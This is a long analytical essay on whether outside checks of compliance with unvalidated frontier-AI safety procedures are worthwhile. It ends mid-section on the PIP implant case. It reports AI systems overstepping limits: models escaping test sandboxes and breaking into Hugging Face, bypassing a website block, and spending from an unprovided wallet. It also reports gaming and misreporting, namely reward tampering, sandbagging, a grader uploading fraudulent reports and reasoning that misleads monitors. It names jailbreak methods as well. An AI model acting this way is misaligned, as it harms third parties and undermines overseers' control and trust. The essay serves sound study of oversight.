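# Is It Worth Verifying Compliance with AI Safety Procedures That Have Not Been Shown to Work?

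## What is verified when AI safety procedures are checked

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, take steps to keep those models from causing harm. For example, a developer may test whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon before releasing it, or filter the model's answers after release. A safety procedure is a step of this kind that is stated in a published policy or an agreement with a government. For most of the industry's short history, only a company's own staff could tell whether it followed the procedures it had announced. Since 2025, California, the European Union, the White House and a group of governments meeting in Paris have each drawn up rules or pledges about such procedures, and most of these involve someone outside the company. Few of these procedures have been shown to prevent serious harm, so it is fair to ask what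 an outside check is worth.

Suppose a developer has agreed to run forty tests on every new model before release. An inspector reads the logs, interviews the engineers, confirms that the tested model is the one on sale, and repeats a handful of the tests herself. She finds that the developer ran all forty and reported the scores honestly. Even though she has made no mistake, she cannot say whether the model is safe, because nobody knows whether a model that passes these tests will behave safely when millions of people use it. The tests may miss the dangers that matter, or the model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

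Her work is *verification*, which means checking whether a claim is true, in this case the claim that the developer followed the agreed procedure. The statement she signs afterwards is an *attestation*. A developer can also attest to its own conduct, though readers will usually give that less weight. *Validation* is the separate job of showing that running the forty tests brings about the safety their designers intended, and it takes research more than inspection. Somebody would have to compare test results with the later behaviour of many models, ideally including some that failed.

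An *outcome check* measures results, such as how the model behaves or what harm it causes, rather than whether a procedure was followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases reported by the developer Anthropic in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Counting such cases is an outcome check, and it doesn't require knowing which procedures the company followed.

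### What an inspector can tell apart

A procedure may or may not prevent the harm it targets, and a developer may or may not follow it. That gives four combinations.

| | The procedure prevents the harm | The procedure does not prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed it | The public has a real protection; the inspector reports a pass | The public has no protection; the inspector reports a pass |
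| The developer skipped it | The public has lost a real protection; the inspector reports a breach | The public has lost nothing; the inspector reports a breach |

A competent inspector can tell whether a developer followed a safety procedure, but not whether the procedure works, because the logs, interviews and repeated tests she relies on would look the same either way. Of the four possible combinations, the most worrying is a pass on a procedure that doesn't work, since the developer, the inspector and the public may all believe that something protects them. If the developer skipped such a procedure, a regulator would be punishing the company for an omission that hurt nobody, although the regulator might still learn something about the company from it.

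If a developer's compliance has nothing to do with whether a safety procedure works, the chance that the procedure protects the public is the chance that the developer complies multiplied by the chance that the procedure works. If the procedure has a one-in-ten chance of working, inspections that raise the chance of compliance from 60 to 100 per cent raise the chance of protection from 6 to 10 per cent. If it has a nine-in-ten chance of working, the same inspections raise the chance of protection from 54 to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general even perfect verification cannot raise the chance of protection above the chance that the procedure works. This calculation leaves out the possible side effects of inspections, such as deterring liars, teaching regulators how the technology works, or making people careless. Much of the disagreement about these checks concerns those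 side effects.

Inspectors check compliance partly because they can observe it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, includes compliance with safety-testing and mitigation protocols among the things that outsiders can verify today or in the near future, along with the amount and location of a developer's computing power. According to the board, even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their models, and techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet reliable enough to satisfy another party.

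In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors verify a company's own claims about safety and security and also evaluate its systems and practices against a standard, which may be the company's stated policy, a regulation or industry best practice. Evaluation lets an auditor object that a company promised too little, even if it did everything it promised. If auditors only verified claims, they would have to pass that company.

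Evaluation in this sense still falls short of validation. A finding that a company meets best practice shows how it compares with its peers, but if nobody has validated the best practice, the whole industry could be in the right-hand column. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of this danger. They want auditors to choose their own metrics and protect the validity of the tests, and they warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They also grade audits by level of assurance, but the grade describes how confident a reader can be in the auditor's findings, whatever those findings are about. Even a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep adjusting their models.

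### Verifying that a developer follows a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. An agreement that requires one makes effectiveness part of compliance from the start. The developer has to argue that its measures are enough, rather than just complete a fixed list of tests, and another body has to accept or reject the argument.

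An appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how outsiders could verify that a developer sticks to its safety case. In the imagined scheme, an international body approves the safety case before training and deployment. The developer might argue that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it will behave well despite being capable of harm, or that AI advisers already known to be trustworthy judge it safe. To support its argument, the developer submits a plan covering, for example, the model's design, training data, planned tests, output filters and permitted uses.

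A developer might depart from such a plan because following it is technically hard or expensive, or because it rules out business that the safety case does not cover. For example, a company approved to use a model only for AI research could not have the same model run a pharmaceutical firm, even if that would be very profitable.

The checks that Scher and Thiergart propose go through the plan piece by piece:

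- Inspectors re-run parts of the training to confirm that it happened as described.
- The developer and the inspectors run the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved.
- The developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in a few secure places, where inspectors can watch whether the promised filters are running.
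- Tamper-resistant logs show whether the experiments cited in the case took place.

The hardest task is to rule out development elsewhere that follows no safety case. If inspectors cannot track the necessary computing power, they would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how well that would work.

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic overall. They think the approach would likely succeed "if the right technologies were developed", and a regime that had to start sooner could make up for immature technology with more access, for instance by letting inspectors read the code. But they add that the safety cases must also be good enough that a developer who follows one runs minimal risk. This raises the problem of validation again, this time for the argument in the safety case instead of the tests. The approving body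 has to solve it before inspections begin, and re-running a training process will not help. They build most of their report around limits on computing power because they find safety cases a difficult goal to discuss given the field's "underdeveloped understanding" of AI safety.

### What current rules check

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves the choice of procedures largely to the developer. Scholars of regulation call such rules management-based, because the firm assesses its own risks and writes its own plan. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, companies design their risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify companies' claims about risks and about how effective their practices are. California's checks therefore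 extend, on paper, to effectiveness. It is less clear whether officials have the means to settle a dispute about effectiveness, and the report finds that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Part of the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, has a broadly similar structure. It gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter write their own safety framework, test their models against it and report to the Commission's AI Office. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, which depends partly on whether their safety measures work. The AI Office can challenge that explanation, but where no scientifically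 proven measure of safety exists, the code cannot provide one.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment that President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). Each is also to have an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports.

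The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*. Press accounts tend to shorten this to whether the controls work, which is a slightly different question. A monitoring system that scans every conversation and flags everything on its designers' list is operating as intended, even if it misses dangerous requests in a form the designers never thought of. On this narrow reading, the auditor verifies the controls but does not validate them. A more demanding reading is also possible, because the accord calls for the controls to ensure that models do not hack into other systems. An auditor could reasonably hold that a control with that purpose has failed if a model hacks something.

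Much will therefore depend on who the auditor is. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would presumably gain from stricter entry rules, but her objection does not depend on her motives.

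The signatories have since agreed on dates. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing its own standards, which the auditor will presumably apply. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

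The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a joint declaration by governments and companies. Its signatories affirm that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) summarises the main pledges as testing the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and sharing warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The French safety group CeSIA complains that the text is too weak.

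A test for dangerous capabilities examines the model itself, which brings the Paris Call closer to an outcome check than the White House accord. Until somebody sets a limit, though, a tester can report what a model is able to do but not whether that is too much. According to Stanciuc, the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. A tester could easily confirm that one exists, but the pledge alone does not show whether it would stop a model that had already copied itself to somebody else's computers.

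### Why rival states find this harder

If the law gives it the powers, a domestic regulator can demand documents from a company, fine it for lying and take it to court if it refuses to comply. Very little of this carries over to an agreement between the United States and China. There is no court above both governments that could order either to open a data centre, and a government that catches the other cheating can do little beyond protesting, retaliating or leaving the agreement.

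The motive to cheat is also stronger. Scher and Thiergart expect that some governments may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement, and they plan for violators with the money and skill of a major state. Such a state could show inspectors a model that had undergone every agreed test while secretly training another. It could spread the secret training over many sites of about 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw around 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it.

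Secrecy limits what inspectors may look at. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that even basic facts, such as the location of computing power, can reveal strategically valuable information. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, partly addresses this by letting one side supply the model and the other supply the tests, with both learning only the final result. The board doubts that it would withstand every attack a state could mount. Opinions about more ambitious hardware, with verification built into the chips, range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

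Conditions like these lead negotiators to focus on procedures rather than effectiveness. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the goals of AI governance can become "concrete, checkable claims". A suspicious rival could in principle check the claim that a developer ran certain tests on a certain model, but not the claim that the model is safe, at least not yet. Secrecy would probably hinder validation more than it hinders verification, because showing that a safeguard holds requires discussing how people have tried to break it, and neither government will want to share that knowledge with the other.

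### The positions in dispute

People who accept all of this still disagree about whether the checks are worth having. Critics argue that a passed check creates false assurance, meaning more confidence in safety than the evidence supports. The most modest defense is that a minimum standard stops careless developers from doing nothing and leaves records from which researchers can learn what works. Another is that inspection makes cheating harder, because a developer has to forge evidence instead of just making a false promise. Some supporters care more about what consent to inspection reveals, and treat it as a costly signal, an act that a party with bad intentions would find too burdensome. Others see early checks as practice that builds the skills, tools and habits of access that inspectors and developers will need once better procedures exist. Some would rather assign scarce inspectors to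 capability limits, which cap how powerful AI systems may become and which regulators usually express through a proxy such as the computing power used in training.

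## How much is known about whether AI safety procedures work

The value of verification depends heavily on how likely the procedure is to work, which nobody knows for most AI safety procedures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, finds only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world. One reason is that developers report too few incidents for anyone to tell.

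Most procedures are therefore unvalidated, meaning that they have not had a fair test. They may still work very well, unlike ineffective procedures, which have had a fair test and failed it. Locking a server room is probably sensible, even for someone who has never run an experiment on locks. The amount of evidence also varies a good deal between procedures, so it may be worth checking compliance with some and not others.

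### What validation would take

Validating a safety procedure, like testing a drug, requires an outcome to measure, a comparison between models with and without the procedure, and enough cases to tell an effect from chance.

Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to measure directly whether a safety procedure prevents them. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a procedure would halve it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would have to observe about 2,300 developer-years with the procedure and as many without it. Six developers would take more than 700 years to accumulate that many. These risk figures are invented, but smaller risks would make the wait longer. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in July 2026 that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may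 be too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Researchers therefore measure something more common, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, and hope that it tracks the harm they care about, but sometimes it doesn't. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) hardly changed.

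A model may also behave differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a careful comparison can therefore be misleading, because a training method that teaches a model to recognise tests and behave well in them will look effective whether or not it changes the model's behaviour in real use.

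Finally, models don't stay in use for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*) and had replaced it as its flagship by mid-October. A year-long study of GPT-5.6 that began on its release date would have ended about nine months after it was replaced. The results might still apply to the successor, but someone would have to show that, because developers shape much of a model's behaviour in the later stages of training, which they change from one model to the next.

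### How the procedures compare

There is no good evidence that any procedure prevents catastrophes, so the grades below concern more common failures. "Good" means that studies or direct demonstrations support the claim. "Partial" means that the evidence comes mainly from stand-in outcomes or a developer's own tests, or holds only in some conditions. "Absent" means that nobody appears to have published a relevant measurement.

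| Procedure | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partial | A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure does not prove that it lacks one |
| Red-teaming | Good for finding flaws, absent for showing that none remain | Red teams find flaws in large numbers, and nobody knows how many they miss |
| Safety training | Partial | Models resist many older attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones |
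| Misuse filters | Good against ordinary misuse, partial against skilled attackers | Evaluators can compare results with the filter on and off |
| Monitoring in use | Partial | Monitors catch real misbehaviour, but the best figures come from developers |
| Model-weight security | Absent | There is only indirect evidence about how well it would stop a capable thief |

### Dangerous-capability tests

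If a model completes a dangerous task in one of these tests, there is little doubt that it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), or the testers may not have given it the right tools.

Developers act on test results. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards. This shows that the tests influence decisions, but not that those decisions were right.

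A test of this kind led to a serious incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an isolated environment. Its models broke out, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the models were looking for the answers to the test. The safety procedure therefore harmed a third party, and any fair estimate of its value would have to subtract that harm.

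The incident also raises doubts about what the scores mean. A model that finds an answer online has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, although breaking into Hugging Face to look for it arguably takes considerable skill. ExploitGym also has 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved, and the test's creators suspect that some are impossible. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the task is flawed, and the total score doesn't distinguish between the two.

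Even a well-made benchmark can fail to show how a model behaves at its worst. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The same five averaged 85.8 per cent when a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try. Across the 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

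These figures probably overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and the exam doesn't test safety. But the difference between average and consistent performance matters more for safety than for tasks like counting objects. Even an accurate report that a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests would not be very reassuring, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer if each attempt is independent.

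### Red-teaming

Red-teamers act as attackers and look for ways to make a model misbehave, and they are good at it. One public initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's rules.

Red-teamers cannot show that a model has no flaws left. According to Bengio and colleagues, the results depend on who is on the team, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use, and some researchers doubt that red-teaming gives reproducible results. A team with little time or access will find few flaws, so its report may look much like one on a safe model. An inspector could verify how many people attacked the model and for how long, which would at least help readers interpret a short list of flaws.

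Finding a flaw helps only if the developer fixes it, and there is some evidence that developers do. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. Developers report that the success rate of these attacks within ten attempts fell between models released in May 2024 and those released in August 2025, though it remained fairly high. The models changed in many ways over those months, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from red-teaming.

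### Safety training

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless mostly by rewarding answers that human raters like. They also train models to refuse known attacks. Most leading models now resist most of the well-known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, but attackers keep finding new ones. Researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data.

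Developers can also remove hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this effective against some unwanted capabilities. It seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge, such as biological threats, than for narrow behaviours. It is also hard to do accurately on very large datasets.

Other parts of training can also counteract safety training. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the Hugging Face incident, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with its environment instead of doing the task as intended. This became more common during one training run. The model may well have received all its scheduled safety training, so an inspector who checked only for that could have missed the problem.

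### Misuse filters

A misuse filter screens what users ask and what the model answers. Filters are easier to validate than most procedures, because an evaluator can send the same requests with the filter on and off. Bengio and colleagues hedge most of the verdicts in their report, but they call filtering "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks". Filters work less well against skilled attackers, who may disguise a request or break it into parts that each look harmless.

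OpenAI had switched off its filters for ExploitGym to measure what the models could do without them. It later estimated that the filters would have flagged the high-risk outputs. It also compared how the models behaved with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use and with the lighter research versions. In preliminary experiments, the customer version cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the baseline.

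This second result concerns instructions more than filters, but it is the closest the public record of the incident comes to a proper comparison with and without a safeguard. OpenAI designed the test after the incident, when it knew which behaviour to look for, and it has an interest in the result. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Still, biased measurement alone is unlikely to produce an effect that large.

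### Monitoring in use

Monitoring covers what happens after a model starts work. Developers often use another AI model to read the actions of an agent (a model that can do things such as run code) and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, less than 0.1 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents went unmonitored, and monitoring found problems that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The most common kinds, which included deception and getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1 per cent of traffic.

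The figure measures how much activity the monitors examined, not what share of the misbehaviour they caught. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Chains of thought are also an imperfect guide, because a model may learn to write reasoning that misleads the monitor if developers reward it for harmless-looking reasoning.

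People can also ignore a monitor that works. On 27 June 2026, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised service offline, but cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The models got out again the next day and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not link its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

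OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but in June the team had two weeks' warning. The more relevant change may be a new rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An inspector could use a log of alerts to check compliance with that rule and, over time, to learn how often the pauses were justified.

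### Model-weight security

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or monitors. Several developers have promised stronger security for more capable models, but Bengio and colleagues' table of technical safeguards and their known weaknesses does not include weight security. A direct test would be to hire capable attackers and publish how far they got, but developers have an understandable reason to keep such results private.

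The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect evidence. OpenAI's models gained administrator control over parts of the company's own research infrastructure. They were looking for test answers, not model weights, which may be better defended. But Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that the Anthropic cases mentioned earlier also began in supposedly secure environments. So at least two leading developers had overestimated how well they had isolated their systems.

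### What the OpenAI incidents show about its procedures

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. Both models had written down doubts about whether what they were doing was allowed.

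The procedures in force did not prevent these nineteen cases. It is much harder to say how many others they did prevent, and without them there could have been twenty cases or twenty thousand. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many comparable tasks its agents carried out without trouble, and there is no comparison group of similar agents that worked without the procedures.

The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence against the filters or OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring, because the filters were off during ExploitGym and the monitoring had concentrated on coding agents instead of research runs. It is good evidence against the sandbox, which was in use and failed, and against the way staff responded to alerts. In the hospital case, OpenAI's automated grader was assessing the model's work but did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. On 6 October another automated grader tried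 to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that relies mostly on public reports, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the documents that developers publish about a model's testing) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have written more down, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's. The compilers say they cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

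In September 2026, outside researchers revealed about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' part in the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said that it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting them (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Less than two weeks later, it published six reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Part of the autumn's rise in known incidents is therefore due to greater openness about them.

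Detailed reports can still help researchers find causes. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents left each other messages on an improvised message board. The 198 tasks that no model has solved make up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This suggests that developers could prevent some misbehaviour by removing impossible tasks from their tests. Difficulty may explain part of the pattern, since the agents also worked longer on hard tasks, but OpenAI could find out by running the same models on a version of ExploitGym without the impossible tasks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information about incidents and make it available to investigators on request. It also notes that chains of thought can help to identify causes.

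### Problems found before release

Failures get more publicity than prevention, so a list of incidents gives a gloomy picture of the procedures. Some developers have changed course before a release. The journalist Alex Heath, quoted on the blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks because it had itself found "various degrees of misalignment" in its unreleased models.

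Outsiders have also had some opportunities to test models. At the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a group of trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed. Hiscott and colleagues compare this with an earlier directive for Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities. Both cases show that a government can obtain time for testing, but neither is yet an example of outsiders finding a flaw that the developer then fixed. Evidence of that would require a published account of the flaw, the repair and a repeat of the original test.

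Such accounts may be scarce partly because outside assessors have limited access and independence. Brundage and colleagues find that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A developer might therefore fix a serious flaw without disclosing it, or publish an assessment's favourable findings and soften the rest.

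More access would not reveal every flaw before release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. She proposes using reasoning models to detect these failures from users' responses. For flaws that testers do find before release, repeating the test after the repair would be an easy form of validation, and an outside inspector could do it.

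## The case against: false assurance and empty compliance

Because there is so little evidence that AI safety procedures work, critics argue that checking compliance with them can leave the public worse off than not checking. Safety staff may spend their time on paperwork. Developers may learn to satisfy the inspector instead of making safer models, and people who hear that a developer passed may relax when they shouldn't. Any of these harms can occur without the others.

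The argument is much older than frontier AI. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when audits spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its internal controls, and the organisation changes how it works to produce records they can check. Power argues that the public expects more from audits than auditors can deliver, and that audits often damage the organisations being audited.

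In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, Power wrote that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, because fraud and waste tend to follow where strict outside oversight is missing. But he objected that Britain had let a narrow idea of audit crowd out other kinds of accountability. Some scholars, including Maltby (2007) in *There is no such thing as audit society*, reject his larger diagnosis. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers his critics with a model of how producing an audit trail shapes an organisation.

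### Paperwork in place of safety work

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organisation might keep up procedures that achieve little. Adopting the procedures that society considers proper brings it legitimacy and money, whether or not they work. But the procedures often get in the way of the job, so the organisation keeps them on paper and lets its staff work as they see fit. Meyer and Rowan call this *decoupling*. They expect it mainly where results are hard to judge, as in schools and research departments, and they think such organisations avoid collecting data on how well they perform. They give the example that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Outside bodies often go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than investigating what lies behind it.

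Frontier AI developers fit the description fairly well. Nobody can easily judge how safe their models are, and the developers need the trust of governments and customers. A decoupled developer would have a detailed safety framework, a trained compliance team and a board committee, but would release its models on the same dates as it would without them.

However, Meyer and Rowan's theory gives some support to inspection. They argue that organisations of this kind try to minimise inspection or turn it into a ceremony, because real inspection could expose the gap between their official procedures and what they do. An inspector who re-runs tests and reads logs would make that gap harder to maintain. They also deny that the confidence these organisations display is fraudulent, and suggest that it may be the best way to get good work out of people when the official rules don't fit the task.

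New York's courts offer a recent example of procedure used in place of evidence. Lawyers there and elsewhere have used AI tools that invent legal cases. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds that the official rules and guidelines call for error rates and independent tests that do not exist, then prescribe training, checklists and careful human review instead. One bar committee questioned whether lawyers can supervise tools they don't understand, but still told them to vet the tools. A reviewer who looks up every case a draft cites cannot tell from the draft that it omits the most important precedent unless she redoes the research herself. She could therefore comply fully with the duty to review and still miss one of the worst kinds of error.

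Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) says developers may do less safety work of their own if they expect auditors to catch the problems, and might use the auditor as a legal shield after an accident. Apollo audits AI systems itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate these dangers, but it presents them as plausible outcomes and not as something it has observed. Compliance paperwork would also do much more harm if a developer took the few people who are good at finding flaws in models off their research to do it, instead of paying for extra staff.

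### What a passed check is worth

A numerical example makes the argument about false assurance easier to assess. Suppose a well-informed observer gives a new model a 70 per cent chance of being safe, and the government allows a release only if that chance is above 90 per cent. An inspector then confirms that the developer followed the agreed procedure.

How far this should change the estimate depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of a pass if the model is safe divided by the chance of a pass if it is unsafe. Say that developers comply for 90 per cent of safe models and 75 per cent of unsafe ones. The ratio is then 1.2. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the model is safe after the check are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

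(0.70 / 0.30) × 1.2 = 2.8, which is a probability of 2.8 / 3.8, or about 0.74.

The model should stay off the market. But suppose the government believes that only 18 per cent of unsafe models would pass. It then uses a ratio of 5, calculates a probability of about 0.92, and allows the release. For 1,000 such models, the two views compare as follows.

| | True ratio (1.2) | Ratio the government believes (5) |
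|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 630 | 630 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 225 | 54 |
| Share of passing models that are safe | 74% | 92% |

The check leads the government to release models it would otherwise have kept off the market, and 225 of them are unsafe, about four times as many as the government expects. The inspector's attestation is true each time, but the government misreads it, and this causes the harm. A government that knew the true ratio would release none of the models, because the ratio would have to be above about 3.9 to justify a release. The check would then have cost some money and changed nothing.

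### Optimising for the check

A developer can lower the ratio by optimising for the check. Apollo Research cites Goodhart's law: a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it. A developer may train its models on the tests or on something very similar. Even if it doesn't, it may discard the versions that fail and keep the one that passes, which could be the one best at deceiving testers.

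Suppose a developer submits one version of its model, and a safe version has a 90 per cent chance of passing while an unsafe one has 18 per cent, so the ratio really is 5. Now let the developer submit up to five versions, all safe or all unsafe, and assume that their results are independent. A developer with safe versions will almost certainly get at least one pass. A developer with unsafe versions will get at least one 63 per cent of the time, so the ratio falls to about 1.6 and the probability of safety after a pass falls from 0.92 to 0.79. The test itself has not changed, and people who had good reasons to trust it may not notice that a pass has become much less informative.

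An inspector could reduce this problem by recording how many versions the developer tried. Apollo also suggests keeping some tests secret from developers. Neither remedy helps much if the developer writes its own procedures, as California's law allows, because it can then promise only what it finds easy to do.

### When people are likely to misread a pass

Ambiguous wording makes attestations easier to misread, as in the White House accord's phrase "operating as intended". New York's court system has a similar problem with its list of approved AI tools. According to Williams, approval means a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for any particular legal task. A busy judge could easily assume it means both.

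Several layers of checking, such as the accord's internal team, outside auditor and board committee, can also look like independent confirmations. Someone who gives each layer a modest likelihood ratio of 1.7 and multiplies the three ratios gets 4.9, almost the same as the mistaken ratio in the example. But if the auditor and the committee both rely on the internal team's records, the three layers together may provide little more evidence than one layer alone.

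Some people also benefit from the misreading. Critics call it *safety-washing* when a developer uses safety work to look more responsible than it is, and *audit-washing* when it uses a weak or narrow audit to deflect criticism. Apollo Research warns that developers could use audits as "fig leaves" for the risks of their models. Auditors may be reluctant to object, because there are only a few frontier developers and an auditor that loses one as a client may lose much of its income. Apollo therefore proposes that regulators choose the auditors.

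One of the two main reasons Brundage and colleagues give for frontier AI audits is that they would enable more confident investment and deployment. That confidence is a benefit if passing an audit is strong evidence of safety, but if it is weak evidence, companies will deploy more unsafe models.

People learn how far to trust a weather forecast because they see the weather the next day. They can't learn how far to trust a check against catastrophes in the same way, because it may pass unsafe models for years before anything goes wrong.

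### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants that went to more than 400,000 women in 68 countries, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*. To sell them in the European Union, PIP needed a CE mark, which signifies that a product meets EU rules. The German company TÜV Rheinland was its *notified body*, an organisation that a member state designates to assess medical devices.

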